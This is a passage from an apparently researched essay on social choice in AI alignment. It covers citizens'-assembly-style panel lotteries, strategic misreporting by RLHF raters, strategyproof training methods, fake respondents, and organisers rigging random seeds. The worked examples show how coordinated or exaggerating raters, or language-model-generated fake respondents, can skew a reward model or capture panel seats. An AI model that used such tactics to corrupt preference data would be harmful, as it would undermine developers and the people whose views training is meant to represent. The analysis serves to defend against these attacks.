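| 1,000 | 100% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 3% |

MaxEntropy therefore offers little protection when a small pool lacks a whole type of person. It also gives some people a lower chance of selection than LEXIMIN does. De Azevedo and Gölz could run it on 78 of 86 real selection problems, and most of the failures involved large panels with many attributes.

Organisers can also recruit more volunteers or drop quotas on attributes that strongly affect who volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that doubling the usual pool size would help substantially. Organisers can check age against documents but not climate concern, so misreporting is hardest to prevent for the attributes most closely related to people's values.

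### Strategic raters

People who rate AI answers can also misreport. In the example of 100 people with scores of 0, 2 and 20, pooled training gave the highest reward to the answer at 2. Its average win rate was 72.5%, compared with 67.5% for the answer at 0. Suppose 11 of the people at 0 pretend to prefer the answer at 20 to the answer at 2. The win rate of the answer at 2 then falls to 67%, and the answer at 0 gets the highest reward. These 11 people have to coordinate, because each one lowers the win rate by only half a percentage point.

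A single rater can do more damage if the developer fits a reward function to each rater and adds them up. Suppose nine of ten raters give answers with sources a score of 1, and the tenth gives them −1. Nobody cares about bullet points, which appear only in the answers without sources. The answers with sources win by 8 to 0. But if the tenth rater picks the bulleted answer almost every time in comparisons where sources don't differ, fitting a Bradley–Terry model may give bullet points a score of 9 for that rater. The answers without sources then win by 9 to 8.

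Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an exaggeration of this kind to prove that when a training method maximises the raters' total welfare, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also show that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof.

They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with ten raters achieves at most a tenth of the best possible average welfare. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the classic theorem that such a rule must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options. Average welfare can be low in both cases, because the other nine voters may disagree with the one who decides, or everybody may dislike both options.

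Their alternative, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a reward function to each rater and takes the median score for each feature of the answers. To allow for estimation error, it picks the model with the highest worst-case welfare across all sets of medians consistent with the data. In the example, the median score is 0 for bullet points and 1 for sources, so the tenth rater gains nothing by lying.

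The guarantee holds only if the developer can vary each feature of the model's answers independently. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. One part of the bound on lost welfare also grows with the number of raters, so doubling the raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant, and most raters supply only a handful. A median can also ignore a minority even when everyone is honest, so this method is a poor fit for a developer who wants a panel to preserve disagreement.

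In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) identify a case in which ordinary pooled training is strategyproof. They assume that raters always choose the answer they prefer and that the model faces the same mix of two-answer questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model gives each person the same average welfare as a system that answers each question with the choice of a randomly picked rater, so a rater who lies only makes an answer they consider worse more likely.

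This is consistent with the earlier examples. Here, every label counts as one vote, so a rater can't exaggerate, and the model reproduces the split between two answers instead of always giving the one with the highest reward. A developer who optimises hard against the reward function loses this protection against misreporting.

Wojtowicz and colleagues add that raters have no reason to lie even if they don't know each person's weight, as long as the weights don't depend on what raters report. Survey weights based on self-reported attributes violate that condition. Picking random raters can be very bad for a minority with strong preferences if the majority weakly prefers the opposite. The loss of total welfare was limited in the four datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, including one of people's preferences between AI answers.

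### How many people lie, and what they need to know

A rule that is open to manipulation may still work well if most people are honest. Gruszecki and Anshelevich consider a single seat and a rule that picks the profile with the smallest total distance to the reported positions. If L of the n people lie whenever it helps them, and no liar can do better by changing only their own report, the chosen profile's total distance to the true positions is at most (n + 2L)/(n − 2L) times the minimum. With 100 people, the factor is 1.5 for 10 liars, 2.3 for 20 and 9 for 40.

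They cite a laboratory vote in which 61.8% of participants reported their true preference whatever the voting rule. If everyone else lied strategically, the factor would be about 7.5, which is not very reassuring. But people who vote insincerely don't necessarily succeed in manipulating the result, and the bound describes the worst case. For the same problem, deterministic strategyproof rules can have a worst-case factor that grows with the population.

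Raters who don't know the rule will find some lies much easier than others. The most likely lie is probably claiming a scarce attribute, because raters only have to guess what kinds of people don't volunteer, and the lie can get them a seat. Even then, they have to expect a quota. Sana and colleagues drew their panel from PRISM participants who had already stated their attributes for another purpose, so those participants had little opportunity to lie for a seat.

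Exaggeration is also easy, and people may do it without any strategy. Free riding, burying a rival answer and breaking up a cluster are less likely, because they require knowing roughly what others will report. A mistaken guess can backfire, and one rater among thousands has little to gain. An organised group could still share this information.

Paid annotators have a more immediate reason to misreport. If a developer drops raters who disagree with its researchers, as OpenAI did when recruiting for InstructGPT, the safest strategy is to guess what the researchers would say. Annotators can do this without knowing anything about the training method, and their guesses hide the disagreement that a panel is supposed to represent.

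A developer can estimate the risk of misreporting under a proposed rule by searching for the lie that most benefits whoever tells it. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that a weak search can miss effective lies and make a rule look safer than it is. They list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

### Fake respondents

Strategyproof rules stop a person from gaining by changing one report, but not by submitting several. Adding five fake respondents at 105 to the 12 people would move the median score from 1 to 95, although no single false report could move it above 1.

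Committee rules are also vulnerable to enough fakes. With n real people and k seats, fakes who all give the same answers can claim a seat once there are at least n/(k − 1) of them. With the 12 people and three seats, six fakes are enough. They also raise the number of people needed to claim a seat from four to six, so neither the four people at 0 nor the four at 1 can still claim their own seat. With 1,000 real people and ten seats, it takes 112 fakes.

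Language models make it easy to produce that many plausible respondents. These fake respondents tend to give less varied answers than real people, which helps them form the tight groups that committee rules reward. A developer could look for suspiciously similar respondents, but might also remove a real minority whose members agree closely. It is safer to verify that each respondent is a distinct person, or to invite people from a population register instead of using an open online form.

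### Manipulation by organisers

Organisers choose the rule, so they can often get the result they want without falsifying any data. For the 12 people, k-means with three equal seats gives the cautious side a majority, k-means with two seats gives a tie, and Greedy Capture with three seats gives the blunt side a majority. Changing the units of answer length can also change which people count as similar.

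An organiser can also manipulate the panel by choosing the random seed, which fixes a program's random choices. Drawing three people at random gives the cautious side a majority 24% of the time. An organiser who secretly repeats the draw up to ten times has a 93% chance of getting such a panel. Rerunning k-means from different starting points can also change which side has the majority.

Organisers can rule out secret redraws by holding the lottery in public. Baharav and Flanigan describe a method already used for citizens' assemblies, in which organisers publish a numbered list of panels, usually 1,000, and draw one live. Volunteers can work out their chances by counting how many of the panels include them. MaxEntropy needs a longer list, and De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that 10,000 panels are enough to keep everyone's chance within 2.5 percentage points of the correct value in a pool of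 1,000 volunteers, with 99% confidence.

LEXIMIN also leaves organisers some discretion, because many lotteries can give each person the same chance of selection but differ in who serves together. MaxEntropy allows only one lottery for a given pool and set of quotas.

A public draw doesn't show that the quotas or the distance formula were fair. Organisers can limit their influence by publishing the attributes, formula, number of seats and selection rule before they see any responses, and by taking the random seed from a later public event, such as a national lottery draw. They still decide which differences between people count when they choose the attributes and formula.
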